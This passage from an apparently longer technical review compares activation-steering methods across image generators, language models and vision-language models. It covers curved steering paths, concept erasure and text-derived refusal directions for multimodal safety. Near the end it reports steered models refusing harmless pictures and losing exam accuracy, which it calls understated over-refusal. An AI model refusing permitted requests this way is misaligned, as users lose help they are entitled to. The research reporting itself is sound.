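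The changes during steering are more telling. As steering strength increased along a straight line, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, and a young face suddenly became elderly. A straight path could also produce these jumps if the response to strength were a steep S-shape. In that case, smaller steps in strength would reveal wavy hair. The numerical comparison allows for this by using the best strength separately for each level and each method, and straight-line steering still scored worse than steering along a curve.

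### How the learned curve works

Their method, KANSteer, learns two functions. One reads an activation and returns a single number z, its position along the concept. The other, γ, turns a position back into a point in activation space. The steering vector is then

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that straight hair is at (0, 0), wavy hair at (1, 1) and coily hair at (2, 0). A straight line from the first point to the last passes through (1, 0) and misses wavy hair. The curve adds (1, 1) to get from straight to wavy, then (1, −1) from wavy to coily. If γ were a straight line, the formula would reduce to the usual αv.

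Butt and colleagues fitted the curve by training both functions to predict the difference between every pair of levels, with a penalty for positions in the wrong order. They fitted it once, on one-step generation with FLUX.1-schnell, and reused it in the other settings.

The table compares the curve with a straight line fitted to the same levels. Directional CLIP is the cosine similarity between the change in the picture and the change in the prompt in CLIP's shared space, so higher is better. FID measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set, so lower is better. The reference set here consists of pictures made by prompting for each level.

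| Setting | Directional CLIP, line → curve | FID, line → curve |
|---|---|---|
| schnell, 1 step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 |
| schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 |
| dev, 50 steps | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 |
| schnell, fitted on the first three levels only | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 |

The curve did better in every setting, including when extrapolating to unseen levels. But passing through the middle levels doesn't explain all of the improvement. Averaged over the ten concepts, the one-step scores at the three middle levels were 0.087 for the line and 0.141 for the curve. At the last level, they were 0.166 for the line and 0.258 for the curve. The gap is larger at the end of the path, where a line drawn through both ends should do best. The line in this comparison was a compromise between all five levels, so it may have missed the last one. The curve also gives each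 patch its own vector, based on the patch's current position, which could help at any level.

In one-step generation, the curve still left 47% of the variation in the model's own displacements unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. The path bent more for some concepts than others, with a straight line missing about 25% of the variation along the learned curve for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. For the seasons, the line had higher directional CLIP scores than the curve at summer and autumn.

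Butt and colleagues also found a problem with measuring steering strength relative to the activation's length. In each picture they examined, the longest patch activation was 120 to 160 times as long as the median, but removing the longest ones did not visibly change the picture. They roughly estimate that such patches could account for 99% of the total squared length.

This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' edits were proportionally much smaller in a transformer-based generator than in a U-Net. On ImageNet photos, they were 0.5 to 1 times the activation's length in the U-Net, but only 0.025 to 0.04 times per block in the transformer. If that transformer has similar outliers, an edit of 3% of the total length would be about 30% of the combined length of all the ordinary patches.

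### Can both sides be right?

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a smile grows gradually, and Butt and colleagues later tested whether each stage matches a named level, so their findings don't contradict each other. Facial expression in FLUX shows why the difference matters. Steering from "sobbing", the straight line scored 0.160 at "smiling" and the curve scored 0.184, so a researcher who checked only for a smile would have judged the two methods about equal. At "neutral", however, the straight line scored −0.010 and the curve scored 0.093.

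That negative average means that at least some pictures moved away from "neutral" when steered towards it. None of these studies counts how many pictures move the wrong way, so this average is the closest they come to evidence of anti-steerable inputs in image generators.

The models differ too. One group edited the bottleneck of U-Nets that each generated one kind of image, while the other edited a transformer block in a general text-to-image model. Running the five-level test on the older U-Nets would show whether their paths also curve.

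Smooth control is possible in more general U-Nets. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards four artistic styles, and similarity to the style rose with every increase in strength. They used a small trained network, rather than a fixed vector, to rescale and shift the activations based on the prompt, mainly in the later steps. At the same similarity to the original picture, a single fixed direction produced only about 69% as much style.

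Much of the evidence for smooth control therefore comes from edits that adapt to the picture, the patch or the prompt. Fixed vectors can also give smooth control over some properties. Wang and colleagues used one to blur the background in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their examples, the blur increased gradually with the strength of the edit, and the main subject often stayed recognisable.

### What else changes in the picture

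Style steering gives a rough check on the theory that side effects grow faster than the intended effect. When Wu and Summa tripled the strength from 0.5 to 1.5 for Art Nouveau, the shift in style grew 3.6 times, from 0.0125 to 0.0449, while the loss of similarity to the original picture grew about five times, from 0.026 to 0.133. The loss would have grown ninefold if side effects increased with the square of the strength, and some of the loss comes from the new style itself. SDXL didn't follow this pattern. Its similarity to the original had already fallen to 0.846 at the lowest strength and fell only to 0.782 when the strength tripled.

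Steering can also change who or what is in the picture. When Butt and colleagues steered a face to middle age in the 50-step FLUX model, steering along the straight line changed the picture by 0.493 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, while steering along the curve changed it by 0.142. In the one-step model, however, the curve changed faces more than the line did when making them smile or laugh.

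Some unwanted changes come from the training data. Wang and colleagues note that 97% of the blond people in their face dataset are women, so a "blond" direction can also encode gender. When they steered towards blond men, 68% of pictures had both attributes, compared with 80% for blond women and 98% for men with other hair colours. The same kind of entanglement made "red" seem important for striped triangles in image classifiers.

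A steering vector can also make pictures less varied. When Wang and colleagues steered towards the kuvasz, a large white dog breed, a difference-of-means vector produced many dogs standing in similar profile poses, and 6.2% of the pictures passed as the right breed. Their method, which uses a trained classifier to find the direction, reached 30.5% with more varied poses. The difference-of-means vector may include the most common pose along with the breed. Judging pictures one at a time would not reveal the lack of variety.

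### Erasing one concept without harming its neighbours

Removing a concept may also affect related concepts that share part of its direction. Gaintseva and colleagues compute a difference of means at the layers where the prompt enters the image generator. They then edit only the patches where the concept's component is positive, with the same formula that Żukowska and colleagues used against misleading words in CLIP. They set the edit's strength to 2, which reverses the component, whereas 1 would remove it. For Snoopy, the component was high only on the patches that formed the dog, so the edit should leave the rest of the picture mostly unchanged.

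Researchers erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated 800 pictures each of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, a dog and a legislator to check for damage to neighbouring concepts. Two fine-tuning methods erased Snoopy well but also altered the other characters, especially Mickey and SpongeBob. Another method preserved them but erased less of Snoopy. Steering balanced erasure and preservation well, though it still altered the other concepts somewhat.

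The damage is easier to measure for artists' styles. Gaintseva and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the artist in each picture before and after they erased one style.

| Erased artist | Erased style recognised | Other artists' styles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 95% → 25% | 95% → 86% |
| Kelly McKernan | 80% → 5% | 83% → 81% |

Erasing Van Gogh's style was less complete but did more damage to the other styles. The two rows use different groups of artists, so the difference may reflect how similar the styles are within each group.

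Damage to unrelated pictures is much harder to see. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, steering reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 646 to 7. SAeUron, which uses SAE features to make a model "unlearn" concepts, left 18. On 30,000 ordinary captions, the average CLIP score for how well pictures matched their captions was 31.3 for the original model, 31.1 with steering and 30.9 with SAeUron. Averages over such varied captions could easily miss damage to a few closely related concepts.

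When Surkov and colleagues tried to erase an object by removing its features from the area where it stood, the model often drew the object elsewhere in the picture. This failure has no obvious counterpart in text. Deletion was the only kind of edit where SAE features did not beat plain steering or single neurons.

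## One method run on both language models and image generators

A few groups have run the same steering method on both language models and image generators, so a difference in results is less likely to come from the method. The fullest example is Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues tested on the language models Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B and the image generators SDXL and FLUX.

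### How Activation Transport works

Unlike a difference of means, AcT makes the move depend on where the input starts. It handles each number in the activation separately and gives each one its own affine map, which is a rescaling plus a shift:

T(a) = ωa + β

Fitting the map takes a source set and a target set of prompts, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences. For each number in the activation, the steps are:

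1. Run both sets through the model and average the number over each prompt's tokens or, in an image generator, over the positions in each picture.
2. Sort the source averages and the target averages from lowest to highest, and pair them in that order.
3. Choose the ω and β that bring the source values closest to their partners, measured by squared error.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order and apply the finished maps before measuring the next layer. Later maps therefore don't repeat a correction that earlier ones have already made. The strength λ then sets how far each value moves towards its mapped position:

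a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that toxic prompts give the values 0, 5 and 10, and non-toxic prompts give 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 5 and 8, so a constant shift adds 3 to every value. The fitted map is T(a) = 0.2a + 7.

| Source value | Constant shift | Affine map, λ = 0.5 | Affine map, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 9.5 | 9 |

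The constant shift gets the average right, but it leaves the lowest value short of the target range and pushes the highest one far past it. Doubling the shift would bring the lowest value up to 6 and send the other two to 11 and 16. The affine map moves the highest value down instead, because it was already too high. (The formula for ω printed in the paper divides by the spread of the target values rather than the source values. That looks like a misprint, since it would give 5 here instead of 0.2.)

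The affine map can overshoot too. At λ = 2, the three values become 14, 11 and 8, which reverses their order. This makes λ = 1 a natural stopping point, which the usual α lacks.

When removing a concept, AcT doesn't move values outside the range seen in the source set, because the fit is least reliable there. In the example, a value of 12 would stay at 12. When adding a concept, AcT moves every value, so 12 would become 9.4.

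### The best strength in text and in images

The table gives the strength that worked best for AcT and for two simpler methods that apply a constant shift. One shifts by the difference of means and is fitted layer by layer, like AcT. The other shifts along the direction of a linear probe.

| Task | Model | AcT | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce toxicity | Gemma2-2B | 1 | 1 | 8 |
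| Reduce toxicity | Llama3-8B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Add a concept | Gemma2-2B | about 1 | about 2.5 | about 5 |
| Increase truthfulness | both language models | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add a style | SDXL | 1 | | 2 |
| Add a style | FLUX | 1 | | 1 |

So the same setting worked in both modalities for AcT, while the linear probe needed retuning. The row for adding a concept is the most convincing because its sweep continued past 1. When a sweep stops at 1, a best value of 1 may only mean that a higher value would have been better. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven concepts, such as football, and had a judge model look for the concept in 500 sentences at each strength. At λ ≈ 1, the median share of sentences with the concept was 87%. Above that, the text quickly became less fluent and the concept faded. Other language-model sweeps show the same rise and fall.

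AcT's affine map reduced toxicity about as much as the difference of means did. On 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, AcT reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.56% in Gemma, and the difference of means reduced it to 0.54%. In Llama, AcT reduced the share from 5.8% to 1.35%, and the difference of means reduced it to 1.38%. AcT lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AcT raised accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% in Llama, and the difference of means scored within a point of AcT on both models. Gemma's activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences do differ in spread, so steering could overshoot there, but overshooting seems to do little harm on these tasks.

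For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used 2,048 captions as the source set and the same captions with style words added as the target set. They tested six styles, including anime, cyberpunk and watercolour. In SDXL, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as having the style rose from about 12% to about 95% at λ = 1, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. At its best strength, the linear probe also produced the styles but tended to exaggerate them and distort the rest of the picture.

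A second image test addressed a known failing of image generators, which often draw a pink elephant when asked for a scene without one. AcT learned to map prompts that mention the animal to prompts that don't, and the elephant gradually disappeared as λ rose from 0 to 1. Steering with the linear probe removed the elephant only at higher strengths, where the rest of the scene was also lost.

### Equal settings, unequal experiments

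The 95% for styles and the 87% for concepts don't show that images are slightly easier to steer, because the two experiments share little besides the method. CLIP chose between "A picture of anime" and "A picture of something", whereas the judge model answered yes or no about a sentence. A style also affects the whole picture, while a concept such as football may need only one word in a sentence.

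The difference in training prompts probably matters more. In the image experiments, each target caption was a source caption with some words added, so the two sets differed only in style. The text experiments used 700 sentences containing a concept and 700 sentences drawn at random from other concepts. Those sets will also differ in topic, vocabulary and perhaps length, and the map learns to reproduce these differences along with the concept.

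Setting λ = 1 means an edit spanning the full distance between the source and target sets, so the size of the edit varies between models, and more extreme target prompts make it stronger. That distance is a sensible unit for tuning, but a shared optimal λ is weak evidence that the response curves have the same shape or that the damage at the peak is similar. An MMLU loss of 1.8 points and a 20% loss of caption similarity have no common scale, and some of the loss in caption similarity simply reflects the new style.

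The choice of layers also differed between models. Rodríguez and colleagues edited the normalisation layers in SDXL and the outputs of most residual layers in FLUX. For the language models, they reported results from whichever type of layer worked best for the task.

### Training all the layers together

AcT fits each layer's map without accounting for its effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which keeps the affine maps but trains them all at once. It runs the source prompts through the steered model and penalises any remaining mismatch with the target prompts' activations at every layer. An optional penalty switches off maps that contribute little. Training took 564 seconds on the toxicity task, compared with 16 for AcT.

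Trained on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced Gemma2-2B's rate of toxic answers to deliberately provocative prompts from 13.4% to 4.0%, while AcT reduced it to 7.8%. On three other language models, the two methods were within about 1.2 percentage points of each other, and AcT did better on one of them.

Adding a concept is the task most like adding a style, and the better of the two methods differed between text and images. In text, a judge found the intended concept in 82% of AcT's outputs and 73% of LinEAS's. In images, ten people compared steered pictures from DMD2, a one-step generator. They preferred LinEAS in 63% of 1,000 choices and AcT or the linear probe in the rest.

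This may not be a true reversal. The human raters weighed style, prompt and faithfulness to the unsteered picture in a single question, while the text judge checked only for the concept. Automatic scores for style were almost equal, at 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for AcT, so the raters' preference must depend on something that CLIP barely detects. Within text, the ranking also depended on the task. When the experimenters combined two concepts, both appeared in 19% of LinEAS outputs and about 1% of AcT outputs.

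LinEAS differed slightly between the two modalities. For images, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues changed the optimiser and the batch size, and switched on the penalty they had left off in the main toxicity test. The final version of their paper, *LinEAS*, calls the method "modality-agnostic" and reports that it also beats earlier steering methods at removing concepts in one-step image generators.

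In the toxicity tests, the effect of steering Gemma with a difference of means depended on how it was implemented. Adding the difference at the middle layer barely changed toxicity. Adding one at every layer reduced toxicity to 2.4%, but exam accuracy fell from 53% to 27%, close to guessing. In the AcT experiments, the difference of means lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.5 points. The AcT version measured each layer after steering the previous ones and edited a different part of the network, and either change could explain the smaller loss. Methods called "difference of means" in text and image papers may differ just as much.

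### Steering only the inputs that need it

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to any existing steering method, so that it acts mainly where the unwanted concept is present. For each token or picture position, a small classifier estimates the probability h that the activation belongs with the unwanted examples, and the edit becomes

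a′ = (1 − h)a + hT(a)

Here a is the whole activation and T is the steering method being gated, at its chosen strength. The classifier is trained on 32 unwanted and 32 neutral examples. Its inputs are only averages over each sentence or picture, because nobody has labelled which words or regions are unwanted.

For text, the researchers compared methods at the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering exam accuracy by more than 3%.

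| Model | Toxic answers, unsteered | Difference of means | Difference of means with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

For images, they steered DMD2 to blur any picture containing a chosen object, such as a banana, a castle or an astronaut. For each of six objects, they used 16 new prompts that mentioned it and 16 that didn't. As the strength increased, plain steering blurred both kinds of picture at about the same rate and moved them equally far from their unsteered versions. With the gate, pictures of the object became much blurrier and the others changed less.

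The gate therefore helped in both modalities. In the text table, it produced a larger effect at roughly the same level of damage. In the image test, it did less damage to unrelated pictures at the same strength.

The banana experiments allow a closer comparison, because the researchers also steered a language model away from bananas. Plain steering with a difference of means turned a story beginning "Once upon a time, there was an old man" into a remark about programming. With the gate, the model continued the story even at twice the steering strength. This is only one example, but plain steering failed here in the same way as when it blurred pictures without bananas, by acting on inputs unrelated to the concept.

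In the text examples, the gate opened widest on tokens where a banana was likely to come up. In images, it usually distinguished pictures with a banana from those without, but it didn't locate the banana, so steering blurred the whole scene. This may be due to the layers chosen rather than to image generators in general, since the Snoopy vector, used at other layers, did single out the dog.

### The same way of finding a direction

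A method can also carry over only in part from one type of model to another. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) uses a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) to find steering vectors for language models. The RFM trains a nonlinear model to predict whether a concept is present, measures which directions in activation space change the prediction most, gives those directions more weight and trains again. After several rounds, the most influential direction becomes the steering vector. As few as 64 labelled prompts are enough. The method adds a vector at every layer and token, at a strength that varies with the concept and the model.

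A later version of this work covered 512 concepts, from fears to locations. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that in this version, newer and larger language models were easier to steer. This complicates every comparison in this section, since a 2-billion-parameter language model could respond worse than a modern image generator because of its size or age.

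Wang and colleagues applied the same direction-finding method to diffusion models but had to change nearly everything else. They add the vector at one block instead of every layer, and only in the middle and late denoising steps. The early steps needed a separate correction, because labelled photos are little help in finding a direction at high noise. Even at high noise, the model's own activations during generation predict which class the final picture will show. But using them to find a direction would require generating and labelling many pictures of each target, which takes a lot of work for rare targets.

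The correction changes the noisy picture itself, not the activations. It estimates how a simple denoiser would clean up the picture if it knew only the target class's average and main patterns of variation, does the same for the whole dataset, and pushes the picture along the difference between the two estimates. With both parts of the method, 96.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures showed the intended class, against 77.1% for the best method that followed a classifier's gradients at every step without extra training. A language model that writes one token at a time has no high-noise phase, so the correction has no counterpart there.

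## Vision-language models: directions taken from images and directions taken from text

The comparisons so far were between different networks, so any difference between text and images could have come from the networks themselves. A vision-language model (VLM) largely removes this problem because image and text tokens pass through the same weights once the image encoder and connector have converted the picture into the language model's format. An experimenter can also add the same vector to either kind of token.

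Most developers build a VLM on a backbone, a language model already trained on text alone. A steering vector can therefore come from images shown to the VLM, text shown to the VLM, or text shown to the backbone before its training on images. If a vector from the backbone still works on the VLM's visual tasks, the later training on images must have left that direction usable.

The designs do vary. Qwen3-VL feeds image information into several early layers instead of only the first, and PaliGemma2 lets its image tokens take in information from the question. All of these models write only text, so researchers judge every effect by the words that come out. (Moving a direction into generated images needs a different kind of model.)

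### Directions taken from images

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of image-derived vectors. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, and computed the difference between the mean activations at the last input token. They then added this vector at one layer at a time with α = 1, which adds the full difference without scaling it. GPT-4o judged whether the concept had appeared by comparing the model's descriptions before and after steering. The table gives the success rate at the best layer for six VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

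| Concept | Comparison pictures | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (fear, disgust) | Pictures that express contentment | 75% | 56–90% |
| Entity (cat, apple) | The same picture with the object edited out | 59% | 40–65% |
| Visual style (cartoon, sketch) | The same picture without the style | 26% | 12–56% |
| Abstract concept (peace, justice) | Pictures of the opposite concept | 25% | 16–36% |

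The ranking may partly reflect how the experimenters built the vectors, because they used different kinds of comparison picture and a different prompt for each category. For emotions, they asked the model to describe the "emotional atmosphere", while for entities they asked only for a concise description. At the last token the model is about to answer, so an emotion vector may encode the emotional words it was going to write as well as what it detected in the picture. Prompt wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the experimenters also asked about style when building the style vectors, and those did badly.

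The scoring rule is a bigger concern because a vector that does nothing can score above zero. GPT-4o was instructed to count a success if the unsteered description already contained the concept and the steered description kept it. This is especially likely for themes such as "peace" that suit many pictures. In Gemma3-4B, steering towards abstract concepts lowered the average raw score of the concept's own word at every layer, yet GPT-4o counted 30% of the outputs as successes. Some of those outputs may have used related words, but others may have counted only because the unsteered description already contained the concept.

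Deng and colleagues also conclude that entities depend on a few layers while abstract concepts are spread across the network. Their index is near 0 when one layer accounts for all the effect and near 1 when every layer contributes equally. It averages 0.07 for entities, 0.34 for styles and emotions, and 0.43 for abstract concepts when calculated from the success rate. But when it is calculated from the similarity in meaning between the output and the concept, all four averages lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and abstract concepts are less spread out than styles or emotions. Default successes could explain the disagreement, since they would raise the success rate by about the same amount at every layer and make a weak effect look widely spread.

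There is stronger evidence that the best layer for steering depends on the concept. In both sizes of Gemma3, vectors for emotions worked best in the middle layers and vectors for abstract concepts in the last layers. Entities had one peak in the middle and another near the end, and styles had no clear peak. Other model families had different patterns. Because the best layer varies by concept, a comparison that uses one layer for all concepts would favour some of them.

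Steering strength had much the same effect as in language models. Success rose as α went from 0.1 to 1. At α = 5, steering still worked in the middle layers but failed in the last ones, where the output broke down. The output's similarity in meaning to the concept kept rising up to α = 5, because text that repeats the concept endlessly still scores as similar. In both kinds of model, whether the curve turns down depends on whether the measure penalises nonsense.

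Subtracting an entity's vector made the model mention the object less often, especially when the edit was made in a deep layer, but the raw score of the object's name rose. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model searches the image harder for the missing object. A simpler possibility is that the other words' scores rose even more, which would lower the name's probability because the softmax depends on each score relative to the rest.

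### Replacing what the picture shows

The vectors above come from the last token, after the language model has combined the picture with the question. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues edited the image tokens instead in *Line of Sight* (2025). They used LLaVA-Next, which joins CLIP's image encoder to the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. For random pairs of ImageNet classes, they averaged each class's activations over all image tokens, subtracted the first class's average from the second's, and added the result to every image token of a picture from the first class. An AI judge rated how far the answers moved towards the second class and how coherent they were, and human raters largely agreed with it on both.

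Steering changed the answers in the intended direction, and it worked better in early layers than in late ones. A photo of a chicken became a roast chicken at moderate strength and a pizza at high strength. A photo of two lions became two people in lion costumes, then two people wearing backpacks. Nothing lies naturally halfway between a lion and a backpack, but at intermediate strength the model described a scene that fitted both. The layout of the original picture also survived. For example, hay bales on a farm became an outdoor picnic when the model was steered towards "pizza".

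The same vector can therefore produce a different description for each picture, even when the steering succeeds every time. A judge who checks only for the target class would miss most of that variation.

### Directions taken from text

Deriving steering vectors from images requires a collection of suitable pictures. Text is easier to collect, and researchers already have many text-based tools. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vectors from a text-only language model work in the VLM built on it.

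Adding an SAE feature for "red" from the language model Gemma2-9B to the image tokens of PaliGemma2-10B changed how the model named the colour of a yellow-orange square. As the strength rose, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange, which peaked at a strength of 50, and then to red beyond 75. Answers shifted from green through teal to blue in the same way.

This seems smoother than the sudden jumps that Butt and colleagues found when they steered an image generator along a straight line. However, the softmax can produce the same pattern without any gradual change of colour inside the model. As in the theory of token probabilities, the probability of "orange" could rise and then fall only because the vector raises the logit of "red" more.

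In their main experiments, Gan and colleagues tried to make the models more accurate. For each of four broad concepts, including spatial relations and counting, they wrote about 20 sentences and marked a key word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". They computed the difference of means by subtracting the average activation of the other words from the average activation of the key words. They chose the layer and strength using one set of questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and measured accuracy on 150 other questions per task. Without steering, the models scored 73–79% on spatial relations and 59–63% on counting. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from steering with the difference of means.

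| Model | Relations: text tokens | Relations: image tokens | Relations: both | Counting: text tokens | Counting: image tokens | Counting: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

With 150 questions, a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers, and a gain of 0.7 is one. The gains on relations are probably real, since they appear in all three models, but those on counting are too small to be sure of. The other methods were less consistent. SAE features gave the best result on counting (+3.3) but slightly lowered PaliGemma2-10B's accuracy on relations. Linear probes changed accuracy on relations by anywhere from −2.0 to +5.3 points.

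For spatial relations, steering the text tokens gained 6.0 points on average, while steering the image tokens gained only 1.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the question. This transfer from a text-only model to a visual task is useful, but it is weaker evidence that text and image tokens share directions.

### Where the gains are large, small or negative

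Gan and colleagues then used the same layers and strengths on five other datasets, choosing only the type of token again for each. The difference of means raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, SAE features by 6.0, linear probes by 3.9 and prompting by 1.0. Prompting had easily beaten steering vectors on Wu and colleagues' text benchmark. The different result here could come from the modality or from the task. Wu and colleagues wanted a concept to appear in the text, which a prompt can request directly, but telling a model to pay attention to positions doesn't make it better at finding them.

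Much of the average gain comes from one dataset, CLEVR, which asks models to count simple shapes. Steering raised Idefics3's accuracy on it from 59.8% to 94.0%, a result Gan and colleagues highlight in the abstract of the version they published in 2026. Without CLEVR, the average gain from the difference of means is about 4.6 points. On Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the task, the same model scored 66.5% without steering, and steering added only 2.0 points. Since the unsteered model did better on the harder task, its low CLEVR score may be due to a problem other than counting, such as misreading the required answer format. SAE features and linear probes also raised its CLEVR score, by 28.2 and 24.7 points, so the improvement didn't depend on one precise direction.

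The average also hides how differently the vector affects individual pictures. On What'sUp-A, which asks about the positions of household objects, the difference of means raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy by 12.7 points but changed Idefics3's by only −0.3. The significance tests that Gan and colleagues report make it possible to work out what happened in Idefics3. McNemar's test compares the number of answers that steering corrected, b, with the number it spoiled, c:

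χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Steering lowered Idefics3's accuracy by one answer out of 358. The reported p-value of 0.904 corresponds to χ² ≈ 0.0145, which implies that steering corrected about 34 answers and spoiled about 35. The vector therefore changed nearly a fifth of the model's answers despite having almost no average effect. In PaliGemma2-3B, the reported confidence interval implies that steering corrected roughly 53 answers and spoiled roughly 7.

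Steering may also have a general effect that doesn't depend on which concept the vector represents. A vector for "attributes", such as colours, also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues compared their vectors with prompts but not with random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much any change of that size helps.

### Text directions that fail on image tokens

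Rajaram and colleagues found that two kinds of text-derived vector did no better than random vectors, and far worse than image-derived vectors, when added to the image tokens at a range of strengths. They built both kinds for each pair of ImageNet classes. The first was the difference between the output weights for the two class names. The second was the difference between the language model's activations for the two names, taken at the layer to be steered.

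This seems to contradict the improvements on visual tasks, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. Rajaram and colleagues steered only image tokens, and Gan and colleagues' gains on relations were also small when they did the same. Rajaram and colleagues also tried to replace one object with another, which needs a much larger change than correcting a doubtful answer. Their text vectors came from bare class names, while Gan and colleagues averaged over many sentences. The colour experiment is the hardest to reconcile, because steering image tokens with a text-derived feature did change the model's answer. However, that experiment used a different model, and a plain square contains little that would counteract the change.

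Transfer may also be easier for instructions than for objects. After a model reads a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, its activation at the next position summarises the task. This activation is called a task vector. Luo, Darrell and Bar found, in *Task Vectors Are Cross-Modal*, that a task vector from text examples can be used on a picture, so that the model answers as if the examples had come with the picture. They copied the activation in instead of adding a direction, and did so at a position after the picture, where the model has already combined the picture with the text.

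### A refusal direction that responds to any picture

Safety is a harder test for text-derived directions, because the vector has to act on some pictures and leave others alone. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, gave VLMs 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests. They kept the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and computed a difference of means at the last token of the input. With d̂ as this direction scaled to length one, their first steering rule was

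h′ = h + α(h·d̂)d̂

The rule enlarges the activation's existing component along d̂, so the activation moves further towards or away from refusal depending on the sign of that component.

They then asked three VLMs to caption safe and unsafe pictures. At α = 1, steering at most layers made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries some information about pictures. But the models also refused many safe pictures. Gemma3-4B refused 96.4% of the safe queries when steered at layer 10. Raising α generally increased refusals of both safe and unsafe pictures, but in Gemma3-4B the refusal of unsafe pictures became less reliable from α = 2.

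This happens because a picture in the input shifts the activation towards refusal, whatever the picture shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any picture adds 8 along d̂, unsafe content adds 2 and safe content subtracts 2. A safe picture then has a component of 6 and an unsafe one has 10. With α = 1, the rule doubles these to 12 and 20, which pushes both towards refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues remove this shift by re-centring. They show the model 128 randomly coloured images, which contain no objects or scenes, and subtract the average activation for these images from the activation for each real picture. In the example, this subtracts 8 from both values, leaving −2 for the safe picture and +2 for the unsafe one, so the sign now shows which picture to steer.

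The full method, MARS, edits only activations whose re-centred component is positive. The edit has length r along d̂, where r is the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of the two text averages (refused and answered). The size of the edit therefore doesn't depend on how unsafe the picture looks, and a component just above zero triggers a full edit. MARS chooses the layer without using safe or unsafe pictures, and steers only while the model produces the first token of its answer.

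The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe pictures that each model refused to caption. The middle column uses MARS without re-centring.

| Model | No steering (safe / unsafe) | Without re-centring (safe / unsafe) | With re-centring (safe / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
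| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Re-centring mainly restores the difference between safe and unsafe pictures. With re-centring, Molmo2 went from refusing nearly everything to refusing 68% of unsafe pictures and 7% of safe ones. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128, as one would expect if the shift is nearly the same for every picture.

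Re-centring was less necessary for the two Qwen models. In Qwen3-VL, it reduced wrong refusals by 12.6 points but also reduced correct refusals by 19.4 points. It may still be worthwhile, because most pictures people submit are harmless.

The direction also worked on video, although the method used no video data. On unsafe videos paired with innocent-sounding questions, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, while InternVL's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. Steering also raised LLaVA 1.5's refusal rate on unsafe pictures by 28 percentage points, even though this older model had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests.

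Side effects varied just as much. On MMMU-Pro, an exam with questions about pictures, four of the five models scored the same or slightly better after steering. Qwen3.5 dropped from 35.6% to 24.5%, a loss similar to those of the steered 70-billion-parameter language models. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, which understates it. The drop probably wasn't due to the shift caused by pictures, because the score without re-centring was about the same (25.8%).

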